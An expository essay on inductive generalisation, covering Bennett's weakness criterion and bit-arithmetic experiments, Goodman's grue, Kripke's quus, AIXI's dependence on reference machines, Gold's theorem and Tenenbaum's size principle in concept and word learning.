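The third proposition rests on a small example, which appears in the preprint and again in the thesis. The language has six complete statements, built from conditions that Bennett labels with letters. The two situations are {a, b} and {e, b}. Three of the six statements complete one of these situations:

- {a, b, c, d, j, k, z}, which is correct
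- {e, b, g, d, j, k, z}, which is correct
- {e, b, c, d, k}, which is incorrect

Bennett lists two solutions, {z} and {j, k}. The statement {z} is shorter and permits only the two correct responses, while {j, k} permits four of the six statements. He says a learner who wants the shortest solution would choose {z}, and one who wants the weakest would choose {j, k}.

But {j} alone is also a solution, because the only one of the six statements without j is the incorrect response. (The preprint places a further condition on solutions that would exclude {j}, but it would also exclude {j, k}.) {j} permits the other five statements, which makes it weaker than {j, k}, and it is as short as {z}. The weakest solution in the example is therefore also one of the shortest, so the example doesn't show that the weakest solution can be longer. It still shows that a preference for shortness doesn't guarantee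 the weakest solution, because a learner choosing between {z} and {j} on length alone might pick {z}.

The mistake is easy to fix. The letters a to h stand for the values of four bits, j means that the first bit equals the third, and k means that the second equals the fourth. The six statements are six of the 16 possible strings. If the other ten are restored and z is true only of the two correct strings, {j} no longer works because it permits 1110. The weakest solutions then have two conditions and permit four strings, while {z} has one condition and permits two strings, so weakness and shortness are different properties. Whether weaker solutions generalise better has to be settled by the first two propositions or by experiment.

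### Arithmetic with a missing bit

Bennett compared the two preferences in a small program that learned to complete strings of eight bits. Each string has four bits of input followed by four bits of output, and obeys the rules of binary addition or multiplication. If the input is a pair of two-bit numbers, for example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10110101. There are 16 possible inputs, and so 16 correct strings. In each trial the program chose one position and deleted the bit there from all 16 strings. The incomplete strings were the situations, and a response put the missing bit back. This was easier than working out a sum, because the learner had seven of the eight bits.

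The program then took 6, 10 or 14 of the complete strings as examples and generated one weakest and one shortest solution to them. Bennett counted a solution as a success only if it permitted exactly the 16 correct strings when given all 16 situations. He ran between 75 and 256 trials at each setting, with fewer when there were more examples. He also recorded the average share of the 16 correct strings that each solution permitted.

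For comparison, the table adds a learner that is not in the paper. It remembers the examples and tosses a coin for any missing bit they don't cover.

| Task and number of examples | Exact success: weakest | Exact success: shortest | Exact success: coin | Share permitted: weakest | Share permitted: shortest | Share correct: coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
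| Addition, 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Addition, 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Multiplication, 6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Multiplication, 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Multiplication, 14 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The weakest solutions succeeded more often at every setting. With 14 examples the gap is far too large to be chance. For addition, the rates are 0.68 and 0.24, with 95% margins of about 0.11 and 0.10 either way. With six examples of addition there is no real difference. The abstract reports that the weakest solutions succeeded at between 1.1 and 5 times the rival's rate. The 5 comes from multiplication with six examples, where the rates are 0.05 and 0.01. If there were 256 trials at that setting, the printed margins correspond to about 12 successes against 2. In *A Formal Theory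 of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025), Bennett describes the same figures as an improvement of 110 to 500%, but a rate 1.1 times as high is an improvement of 10%.

Exact success is a fair measure because it penalises a solution for permitting anything wrong. The average share isn't, since a rule that permitted every string would score 1. The shortest solutions still scored oddly low on it, averaging 0.48 for addition. Every solution has to permit its own examples, and six examples already make up 0.375 of the total, so the shortest solutions permitted the correct bit in only about a sixth of the unseen strings. Coin tosses would have got half of them right. The shortest solutions probably often permitted neither bit, which would make them closer to lists than to general rules. With 14 examples, they reached exact success about as often as coin tosses would. Weakness therefore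 outperformed a poor alternative, and another way of measuring length or of writing the rules might have produced a better one.

How the program found its candidates matters for the same reason. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* reports that the program used A-star search, a standard method of looking for a best solution without trying every possibility. The candidates were expressions in propositional logic, and the details of how the program built them are in the accompanying code. The program must have been restricted in which expressions it could use. Otherwise, the weakest expression to fit the examples would have been equivalent to the permissive rule. It would have allowed both a 0 and a 1 in the unseen strings, and would almost never have recovered exactly the 16 correct strings. The weakest solutions did recover them in 68% of trials with 14 examples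 of addition, so that success must have been partly due to the restriction.

The experiments also don't test the theorem under its own assumption. Addition and multiplication are very regular tasks. If the 16 missing bits were equally likely to be anything, four possibilities would remain after 14 examples, and no method could recover the right one more than a quarter of the time on average. A success rate of 0.68 is possible only because the tasks have a pattern that the candidate rules can capture. The experiments are evidence that preferring weak rules can help on patterned tasks, given one way of writing the rules and one way of searching for them. They can't show how often it would help on other tasks.

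Multiplication has a further complication if the input is a pair of two-bit numbers. Since 0 × 0 and 0 × 1 are both 0, their strings differ only in the last input bit. Deleting that bit leaves the same seven bits, so both 0 and 1 are correct completions. A learner whose examples include only one of the two strings will treat the other as an error, so no solution that fits those examples can solve the whole task. This may be one reason why multiplication has the lower success rates.

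### Larger systems

Bennett thought that weakness explained the success of the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that infers rules from sequences of observations. The program considers only rules that apply to every object of a kind. In Bennett's view, this restriction maximises weakness for the tasks that the program's vocabulary can describe. But it also shortens the rules, since one general rule replaces many rules about particular objects, so we can't tell from the program's success whether weakness or shortness matters.

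Ordinary training adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit the examples, but it doesn't aim for weakness. Bennett proposed training one network to judge whether a response to a situation is correct, making that network as weak as the examples allow, and then using it to train a second network that produces responses. He noted that someone would first have to find a way to estimate how weak a network is. Calculating weakness exactly is infeasible for a large vocabulary, because n conditions can give up to 2ⁿ statements.

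More recent work on networks bears on the other half of his claim, that simplicity is not what makes a solution generalise. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an experiment on activation functions, the fixed curves that networks apply to signals between layers. Standard activation functions bias a network towards simple solutions even before training begins. The experimenters instead learned the curves, without requiring them to be smooth or always increasing, and chose them for how well the resulting network generalised on a particular dataset. Networks with the learned curves generalised better than those with standard ones, and the improvement came from more complex solutions, so a preference for simplicity can hurt generalisation on some datasets. The experiment didn't measure weakness, so it isn't evidence that the better solutions were also less restrictive.

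The problem with the permissive rule would also affect Bennett's proposal for networks. The weakest possible judge accepts every response in every situation that the examples don't cover, so a second network trained on its verdicts would learn nothing about those situations. To avoid this, an engineer would have to limit what the judge can represent, or require it to accept only one response in each situation.

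## How the choice of language decides which rule is general

So far the learner has described cards by colour and shape. In those terms, the rule "everything left except the blue square" needs an exception, while "circles left, squares right" does not. But a learner with different words would need exceptions in different places. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman showed that this problem affects every inference from observed cases to new ones.

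### Green and grue

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented a rival word. Pick some time t in the future. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because t hasn't arrived yet, also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before t, which are blue according to the first and green according to the second. (No emerald has to change colour for the first to be true. The unexamined ones could have been blue all along.)

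The obvious complaint is that "grue" is contrived, since its definition mentions a time and switches between two colours. Goodman replied with a second word, *bleen*, which reverses the colours. The four words can then define one another:

- grue: green if examined before t, otherwise blue
- bleen: blue if examined before t, otherwise green
- green: grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen
- blue: bleen if examined before t, otherwise grue

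Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before a time t and bleen after it. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* uses "now" in place of t, so the two hypotheses already give different predictions for the next emerald.

Predicates that we may extend from observed cases to unobserved ones are called *projectible*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that learning by induction requires telling these predicates apart from the rest. The form of their definitions can't distinguish them, because the two pairs have definitions of the same form. According to the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, a learner who projected every regularity he found would end up supporting any hypothesis on any evidence. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right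 formal relations between sentences. Using the wrong category makes the induction invalid, even though categories are neither true nor false.

### Grue on the cards

The choice between colour and shape has this structure. The learner has seen both *matched* cards (the red circle and the blue square) and neither *mixed* card (the blue circle and the red square). A card is red if it is a matched circle or a mixed square, and it is a circle if it is a matched red card or a mixed blue card. "Red" is therefore related to "circle" as "grue" is to "green", with "matched" in place of "examined before t". Since "matched" has nothing to do with time, banning words that mention times would not help to choose between the two rules.

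Any two of the three features (colour, shape and match) are enough to identify a card. Three hypothetical learners each have words for two of these features, as well as for left and right. All three see the red circle go left and the blue square go right, and look for the shortest conjunctions that work, as the 2021 definition of an intensional solution requires.

| Words for the cards | Intensional solutions to the two examples | Blue circle | Red square |
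|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | four, including both sortings | undecided | undecided |
| Shape and match | circle and left, or square and right | left | right |
| Colour and match | red and left, or blue and right | right | left |

The second learner is certain that shape matters, and the third is certain that colour does. To state the colour rule, the second learner would need four conjunctions of three conditions each, such as "matched and circle and left", which together list every correct response. So one learner's intensional solution is another learner's extensional solution, although both describe the same sorting of the cards.

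Other words can make other sortings easy to state. If a language has one word for "blue square" and another for all the remaining cards, the rule "everything left except the blue square" takes two conjunctions of two conditions each, as the shape rule does.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is now working out 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that by "plus" he has always meant *quus*:

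x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, 5 is the answer that agrees with what he meant in the past. All his earlier sums fit both functions. Kripke asked what fact about the man makes it true that he meant plus.

The man might reply that he was following a rule: count out one heap, count out another, then count the two together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". A more promising reply is that he was disposed to answer 125, meaning that he would have given that answer if anyone had asked. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits the man's dispositions as well as addition does. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit doesn't thereby mean some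 other function for which his answers are correct.

This is also a problem for Carnap, who thought a linguist could choose between "horse" and "horse or unicorn" by asking Karl about possible animals. Karl's answers can rule out many dictionary entries, but he can answer only finitely many questions and may misjudge some cases.

Goodman assumed that "green" and "grue" have definite meanings and asked which of them a learner should project, whereas Kripke asked what gives a word a definite meaning. Applied to a task, Goodman's problem is about what the learner should infer, while Kripke's is also about what the setter meant. With four cards, the setter can avoid Kripke's problem by deciding each case separately. If the task is too large for that, the setter has to rely on a rule in his head, which a sceptic can reinterpret just as the learner can misread the examples. Simplicity may be a good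 reason to guess that the setter meant plus, but as Kripke pointed out, it can't be the fact that makes the guess correct.

### Entrenchment, kinds, natural properties and shared lives

Goodman's answer to his riddle was *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that applies to the same things, to make predictions. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicate. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue", which people have almost never used to make predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarked that this solution has received surprisingly little attention.

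Entrenchment gives the expected answer about emeralds but doesn't help with the cards, since "red" and "circle" are both old, common words. Entrenchment also depends on which predicates people used in the past, and Kripke's sceptic can claim that by "green" they always meant grue. A newly built machine has no record of predictions, so its designer would have to supply one.

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. He thought natural selection explains why this sense works as well as it does, because animals that grouped things badly tended to die before they could breed. This explains well why people share so many expectations about food and danger, but it is not an argument against "grue". If t lies in the future, animals that grouped things by grueness would have done exactly as well up to now. Quine would not have minded, since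 he was willing to use science, including its inductions, to explain why induction succeeds. He also thought that science improves on the inborn sense of likeness, and his example was colour, which matters more to our eyes than to physics.

David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whatever language anyone speaks. A few are perfectly natural, and the others are more natural the more simply they can be defined from those few. Lewis applied this to meaning as well as to induction. He held that when several interpretations fit what a speaker says and does, the correct one assigns more natural properties to the speaker's words, so "plus" means addition rather than a less natural function that also fits the speaker's usage.

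If Lewis was right, both puzzles have an answer that doesn't depend on the learner. But the learner still has to find out which properties are natural, and setters often want a rule that isn't. For example, nobody could derive the rules for castling in chess from the structure of the world. Lewis also allowed that a speaker's use of a word can outweigh naturalness, so someone who deliberately defines quus can mean quus. The most natural rule is therefore at best a good first guess for the learner. Measuring naturalness by definitions also requires a preferred language, whose basic words name the perfectly natural properties.

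The last answer is that the learner should resemble the setter. Bennett and Maruyama argued that a machine needs experiences and goals comparable to ours, including some equivalent of hunger and pain, to communicate with us. They thought a loose resemblance would be enough, since people can communicate with dogs. In the follow-up paper, Bennett imagined a machine with a dog's body and urges living among dogs. It hears a bell, sees the dogs run to the food, and comes to treat the bell as a sign of food.

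This answer suits artificial tasks better than the other three. A learner who divides up the world as the setter does will often guess what the setter wants, even if the division is arbitrary in terms of physics. But two people with the same eyes and upbringing can still disagree about whether the first two cards illustrate colour or shape. A shared life also doesn't provide the fact that Kripke's sceptic asked for, since people who agree on every sum they can do might still diverge on longer ones. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepted that there is no such fact, and held that a community is entitled to say someone means plus as long as his answers keep agreeing with theirs.

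### A reference machine that makes AIXI obey

Mathematical models of ideal learners also depend on the choice of language. Solomonoff's learner gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, serves as the language. For pure prediction, the choice of machine has a limited effect. A program for one machine can run on another if a translator is placed before it, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the program's length and a correspondingly limited number of wrong predictions, though that number can be large. If a machine has no program shorter than m bits, the learner is not guaranteed to make fewer than m mistakes.

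The limit does not hold for AIXI, which has to choose actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing. They imagined a trap that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect the world to behave, as long as the agent keeps to the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the trap never gives any reward again.

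Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose the machine gives the trap a starting weight of ½ and AIXI's ordinary mixture of possible worlds a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. While the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. It continues to believe in the trap with probability 1/(1 + ε). Departing from the policy earns nothing in the trap and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

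ε/(1 + ε) < ε

The agent will stick to the policy if it expects the policy to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure of the trap, and it will stick to any policy that it expects to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter called this a *dogmatic prior*. In a game that pays one point for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns enough that the agent keeps following it, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right. The threat of later punishment has no effect on an agent that cares only about the next reward.

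They also described an *indifference prior*, which makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example, a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

These results also undermine a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. On a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum while an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

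Such machines are hard to rule out as unnatural. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translator between any acceptable machine and some standard one, but someone would then have to choose the standard. The dogmatic machine would also be fairly close to the ordinary one. With ε = 0.01, it needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to include the policy, but a policy like "do nothing" is short. In 2010, Markus Müller had tried to identify natural machines by how short a program one machine needs to simulate another, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist.

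AIXI is worse off than someone who projects "grue", who finds out that he was wrong when he examines an emerald after t. AIXI never tests the threat, because the threat stops it from trying anything else. Leike and Hutter attributed this to a lack of exploration. An agent that explores more can escape a bad prior, but it may have to take actions that it has good reason to think are dangerous.

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a forum post, suggests judging a theory by what would exist if it were true instead of by the length of its description. The learner divides belief equally among broad theories, and then among the specific hypotheses within each. Each hypothesis therefore gets a smaller share if its theory allows many of them.

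For the cards, the broad theories might be "sort by shape", "sort by colour" and "any sorting at all", which contain 2, 2 and 16 hypotheses respectively. After the two examples, the shape rule and the colour rule each have a probability of 45%, and the two sortings with an exception have 5% each. So this approach does make sortings with exceptions less probable. But if "sort by match" replaces "sort by colour", the shape rule rises to 75% and the colour rule falls to about 8%. The post acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as a broad theory. One commenter adds that for any such way of describing the world, one could design a reference machine on which the same hypotheses have short programs.

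### A physical vocabulary

In Bennett's view, AIXI's problem comes from separating mind and body as Descartes did. AIXI is a program that can affect the world only through a machine that interprets it, so its performance depends on the interpreter as well as the program. Bennett proposed making the learner part of the world, with the universe as the only interpreter. The vocabulary is then the finite physical machinery that the learner thinks and acts with, so nobody has to choose a language to describe it in.

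That settles which language a learner has, but not whether the language suits the task. An engineer could build one sorting machine with detectors for shape and match, and another with detectors for colour and match. Both vocabularies would be physical, but the machines would still draw opposite conclusions from the same two cards.

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, extends the argument to an unrestricted vocabulary. He treats a condition as the set of states in which it is true. The cards have eight complete states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such sets. If each set has its own word, a single word can replace any combination of conditions by naming the states in which they all hold. The shape rule, the colour rule and the list of examples are then all one word long, so a learner who prefers short statements has no reason to choose one over the others. Bennett concludes that complexity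 is an illusion created by restricting the vocabulary.

The proof has a flaw that also matters for weakness. It includes the false claim that the long statement and its one-word replacement have the same extension. The two are true in the same states, but Bennett defines an extension as a set of statements, and their sets differ. In the small vocabulary, "circle if and only if left" and "red if and only if left" together amount to the list. If we add a word that is true of only the two examples, four statements in the enlarged language include the new word, and four include the shape condition. By Bennett's count, the list is now as weak as the shape rule, although it permits two states and the shape rule permits four. Only two statements include the original pair of conditions, which permits the same two states as the new word. Counting states avoids this problem, but weakness as Bennett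 defines it depends on the vocabulary, just as length does.

Bennett's second result concerns finite vocabularies, some of which give weak constraints short forms. In these, preferring short statements also tends to select weak ones, so shortness can go along with good generalisation without causing it. He compared this to ambulances, whose passengers die more often than other people, mainly because they were already badly injured.

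The result shows only that such vocabularies exist. Others do the reverse, for example by giving a single word to a very specific list. Bennett argued, but did not prove, that we should expect the helpful kind. People design computer languages to be as versatile as their purpose allows, and natural selection favours adaptable organisms. But each new word can double the number of statements a learner must search, which favours a small vocabulary. A small vocabulary that can still express weak constraints has to express them briefly.

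This is plausible for organisms, but it assumes that weaker constraints generalise better, which Bennett proves only under a lenient test of success. It also resembles Quine's account of natural kinds and has the same limitation. Selection can explain why a vocabulary suits the tasks that shaped it, but it doesn't guarantee that the vocabulary will suit a new task or a task setter who wants something unusual.

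Bennett conceded in 2021 that designing a suitable language was difficult. His later work suggests how evolution might have dealt with this problem for animals. For a machine, engineers still have to solve it when they choose the sensors and decide how to encode what they detect. An engineer who wants the cards sorted by shape could leave out the colour sensor, and a red circle on the left and a blue square on the right would then be enough to teach the rule. But the engineer has to know beforehand that colour is irrelevant. If the next task setter wants the cards sorted by colour, circles will appear on both sides, and a machine without a colour sensor will find no rule.

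## How the choice of examples changes which rule to prefer

In the card task, a learner who saw the red circle go left also learned that it must not go right. Often, though, a learner sees only members of a category. Children mostly hear sentences that are acceptable in their language, and a new loan officer may see only the applications that the bank approved. With such examples, the narrowest rule that fits can be a better choice than a broad one.

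Suppose the setter wants all circles on the left and shows only cards that go there, beginning with the red circle. The learner thinks the left pile could be for red circles, all circles or all cards. If he guesses "red circles", he will correct his guess when the setter eventually puts the blue circle on the left. If he guesses "all cards", every card he sees will fit his guess, and he will never find out that squares go on the right.

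### Gold's theorem and the subset principle

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about this problem, treating a language as a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the language, in which every string in the language appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses which language the strings come from. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is the same and correct, even if the learner never knows that point has come. A class of languages is learnable if a single procedure succeeds on every language in it, whatever order the strings come in.

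Gold showed that no procedure can learn a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The same proof works with numbers. Suppose the target is either the set of all even numbers or some finite set of even numbers. An opponent shows the learner 2 repeatedly until it guesses {2}, which it must eventually do because {2} might be the whole target. The opponent then adds 4 and repeats the two numbers until the learner guesses {2, 4}, then adds 6, and so on. Every even number eventually appears, so this is a fair presentation of the even numbers, yet the learner never stops changing its guess. If it instead settles on "all even numbers" at some point, it will be wrong whenever the target is the finite set it has seen so far.

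Positive examples alone never contradict a candidate that contains the right set plus extra numbers. This difficulty disappears if the learner also sees numbers labelled as not belonging. He can then list the candidates and always guess the first one that fits every example so far, because some example will eventually contradict each wrong candidate ahead of the right one.

Much of the later research on inductive inference grew out of Gold's model, according to Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Roughly, each language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate within it fully contains. If the candidates for the left pile are "red circles", "circles" and "all cards", the red circle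 and the blue circle together are a tell-tale for "circles". In Gold's example, the even numbers have no tell-tale because any finite set of them is itself a candidate.

This suggests a policy, which Robert Berwick applied to language acquisition in 1985 as the *subset principle*. The learner guesses the smallest language that fits the examples and moves to a larger one only when a new example doesn't fit. Later examples can then correct his mistakes. But the policy doesn't determine how to choose between candidates that overlap without either containing the other, such as "red cards" and "circles", which both include the red circle. And if every finite set is a candidate, the smallest one that fits is always the list of examples, so a learner following the subset principle only repeats the examples he has seen.

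Gold's theorem became part of an argument that children are born with knowledge specific to language. In Johnson's (2004) account of the argument, a child who gets no corrections must have some other way of avoiding languages that are too large, and this ability appears to be unlearned and to serve only language. Johnson also notes that people disagree about what the theorem shows. It shows that the learner needs either a restricted set of candidates or more information, but it leaves open whether the restriction is innate. It also assumes that the learner must succeed even against an opponent who watches his guesses and picks the next example to mislead him. Parents don't talk to their children like that, and a learner who knows something about where his examples come from can do better.

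### Sixteen, eight, two and sixty-four

A computer has a rule that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. It picks four accepted numbers at random and gets 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people immediately think of powers of two. "Even numbers" fits just as well, but if that were the rule, four random picks would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used this game to study how people generalise, and he called the reasoning behind it the *size principle*. (He developed the theory further with Thomas Griffiths.) Let h be a rule that accepts |h| numbers. If h is the true rule and the computer draws from the accepted numbers at random, each of them has a chance of 1/|h| of coming up. For n independent draws, the probability of the examples X is

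P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if h accepts all of them, and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this by how plausible he found h beforehand:

P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

There are 50 even numbers from 2 to 100, but only six powers of two. A single example such as 16 therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four such examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. The last three examples fit both rules, but they still change the odds between them.

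The calculation depends on how the computer picks its examples. Suppose it draws any number from 1 to 100, without regard to the rule, and then announces whether the rule accepts it. It draws 16, 8, 2 and 64, and says "yes" each time. The chance of drawing those numbers was the same under either rule, and both rules require a "yes" for each. The factor of 4,800 therefore disappears, and these examples should not change the learner's opinion of the two rules. However, the learner can now also hear "no". The two rules disagree about 44 of the 100 numbers, so the probability that ten such draws fail to separate them is 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3%.

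Tenenbaum called drawing from the concept *strong sampling*, and psychologists call the other procedure *weak sampling*. If the computer draws from all the numbers but shows the learner only those the rule accepts, this is also strong sampling, so the preference for small rules returns.

Used alone, though, the size principle favours the set that contains only the examples. The set {2, 8, 16, 64} is smaller than the set of powers of two, so the four examples are (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as likely under it. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) pointed out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that a learner who starts by thinking all sets equally likely will always find the list of examples the best hypothesis, and so will never generalise. The probability P(h) therefore has to be low for such sets. Tenenbaum's model gave them zero probability. It had 5,083 candidates, of which 33 were mathematical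 properties like "even" or "multiple of ten" and the rest were unbroken ranges like "16 to 23". He chose these two kinds because they had emerged from earlier data on which numbers people find similar.

Eight people played the game, rating how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers middling ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 1 if it was a power of two and near 0 if it wasn't. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple property, ratings fell with distance from the examples and dropped below one half about two or three numbers outside their range.

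The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that always picked the smallest fitting candidate accounted for only 47%. So these players behaved more like someone who spreads belief over several rules and gradually concentrates it on the narrow ones, rather than following the subset principle. Eight people are a small sample, and Tenenbaum had built the list of candidates to resemble human ideas about numbers, so the fit is better evidence of how people weigh rules than of where the rules come from.

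### One Dalmatian or three

Word learning raises the same question. Someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, and if the next two feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit. Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to choose, from 24 photographs, the objects that a new word named. The students saw either one example of the word or three, which could be three Dalmatians, three kinds of dog or three kinds of animal. The experiment also used vegetables and vehicles in the same way.

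| Examples shown | Same narrow kind chosen (Dalmatians) | Other members of the middle category chosen (dogs) | Other members of the broad category chosen (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Three animals | 94% | 91% | 87% |

After two more Dalmatians, the students chose other dogs 16% of the time, down from 76%, although every meaning that fit the first Dalmatian also fit the other two. After three different kinds of dog, they chose other dogs 91% of the time and other animals only 4%.

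The effect depends on the number of different examples, as the size principle implies, rather than on how many times people hear the word. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a version with 36 children aged three and four. Some children saw one object and heard its name three times, while the others saw three objects and heard the name once for each. The children extended the word to the middle category 40% of the time after seeing one object, and 6% of the time after seeing three objects of the same narrow kind.

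Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, doubted that the students were reasoning about probabilities. Three Dalmatians side by side are easy to compare, and comparing them draws attention to what they share. When all the examples were on the screen together, people chose other members of the middle category 48% of the time after one example and 11% after three, the same narrowing as before. When the examples were shown one at a time, the effect reversed, from 31% after one example to 53% after three. Even six examples, shown one at a time, didn't make people more cautious.

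But Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the trials, putting the sets of three before the single examples. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, varied the timing, the order and two other details separately in 12 online experiments with 50 people each. They found a large narrowing effect whenever the single examples came first, whether people saw the objects together or one at a time. When the sets of three came first, the effect vanished or reversed slightly. They suggest that people who had already seen three green peppers remembered them when a single green pepper appeared later, and so didn't treat it as a lone example. This explains the lack of an effect better than the reversal, but it removes most of the case against the size principle.

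### Do people notice who chose the examples?

Narrowing after three examples makes sense only if someone drew the examples from the category. Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people care about this in another study. Lewis and Frank describe and repeat it in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. Every participant ended up seeing three examples of the same narrow kind. For some, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. The others saw one example, picked two more objects themselves and were told they were right. A learner's own picks are guesses, so their similarity is little evidence of what the word means. As the theory predicts, people who picked objects themselves extended the word more broadly than those whose teacher picked all three.

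The original study had only 14 adults and 24 children. The effect for adults was 1.49 on Cohen's d, a scale on which psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium, but the margin of error ran from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank ran five replications, four of them online. All five effects were in the same direction, though only two were statistically significant. Combining them with the original data gave an effect of 0.53, about a third of the first estimate. The design may understate the effect, because the researchers could keep only those self-directed learners who had picked objects of the same narrow kind, and people who choose cautiously may also generalise cautiously.

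Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found similarly mixed results with a different kind of task, in which people inferred which things share a property. They followed the size principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the category, but not consistently. Lewis and Frank also cite evidence that people differ a great deal in what they assume about sampling. So people seem to take account of how examples were selected, but less reliably than an ideal learner would.

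### Narrow rules and weak rules

Preferring the narrower rule doesn't contradict Bennett's advice to choose the weakest rule that fits, because narrowness and weakness measure different things. If the task is to answer "yes" or "no" for each number up to 100, then "yes to even numbers, otherwise no" and "yes to powers of two, otherwise no" each permit one answer per number, or 100 responses in total. The rules are equally weak, so weakness can't decide between them, just as it couldn't decide between shape and colour. The size principle can, because it counts only how many numbers get a "yes".

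The two preferences conflict if the task is to name an acceptable number. "Even" then permits 50 responses and "power of two" permits six, so "even" is weaker. But this task has only one situation, and Bennett's definitions treat any response missing from the examples as incorrect in the situations the examples cover. Strictly, only the list of the four example numbers would fit. His formalism therefore cannot represent a learner who has seen some of the acceptable responses and knows there are others.

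When someone has to choose between a broad and a narrow rule, the source of the examples and the seriousness of possible mistakes both matter. Bennett's count treats all the remaining tasks as equally likely however the examples were chosen, so it ignores any evidence their source provides. It also gives no penalty for permitting an incorrect response, whereas the subset principle puts avoiding that mistake ahead of almost everything else.

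Suppose a learner thought "even" and "power of two" equally likely before the game began. After the single example 16, the probability that the rule accepts 10 is about 11%. The learner should still accept 10 if wrongly leaving a number out is more than about eight times as bad as wrongly including one. After all four examples, leaving a number out would have to be more than 4,800 times as bad. Someone learning which mushrooms are safe to eat should therefore stay close to the examples, while a doctor learning which rashes call for a blood test can include cases less like the examples.

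A learner doesn't have to commit to either kind of rule. In the late 1970s Tom Mitchell introduced the *version space*, the set of all candidate rules that fit the examples so far. The learner needs to record only the most specific and most general rules in this set, because every rule between these two boundaries also fits. The Candidate-Elimination procedure in Riddle's lecture notes works this way. In the table below, the learner assumes that some combination of colour and shape describes the cards on the left.

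| Next card shown | Most specific description of the left pile | Most general descriptions | Descriptions that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, left | red circles | all cards | 4 |
| Blue square, right | red circles | red cards; circles | 3 |
| Red square, right | red circles | circles | 2 |
| Blue circle, left | circles | circles | 1 |

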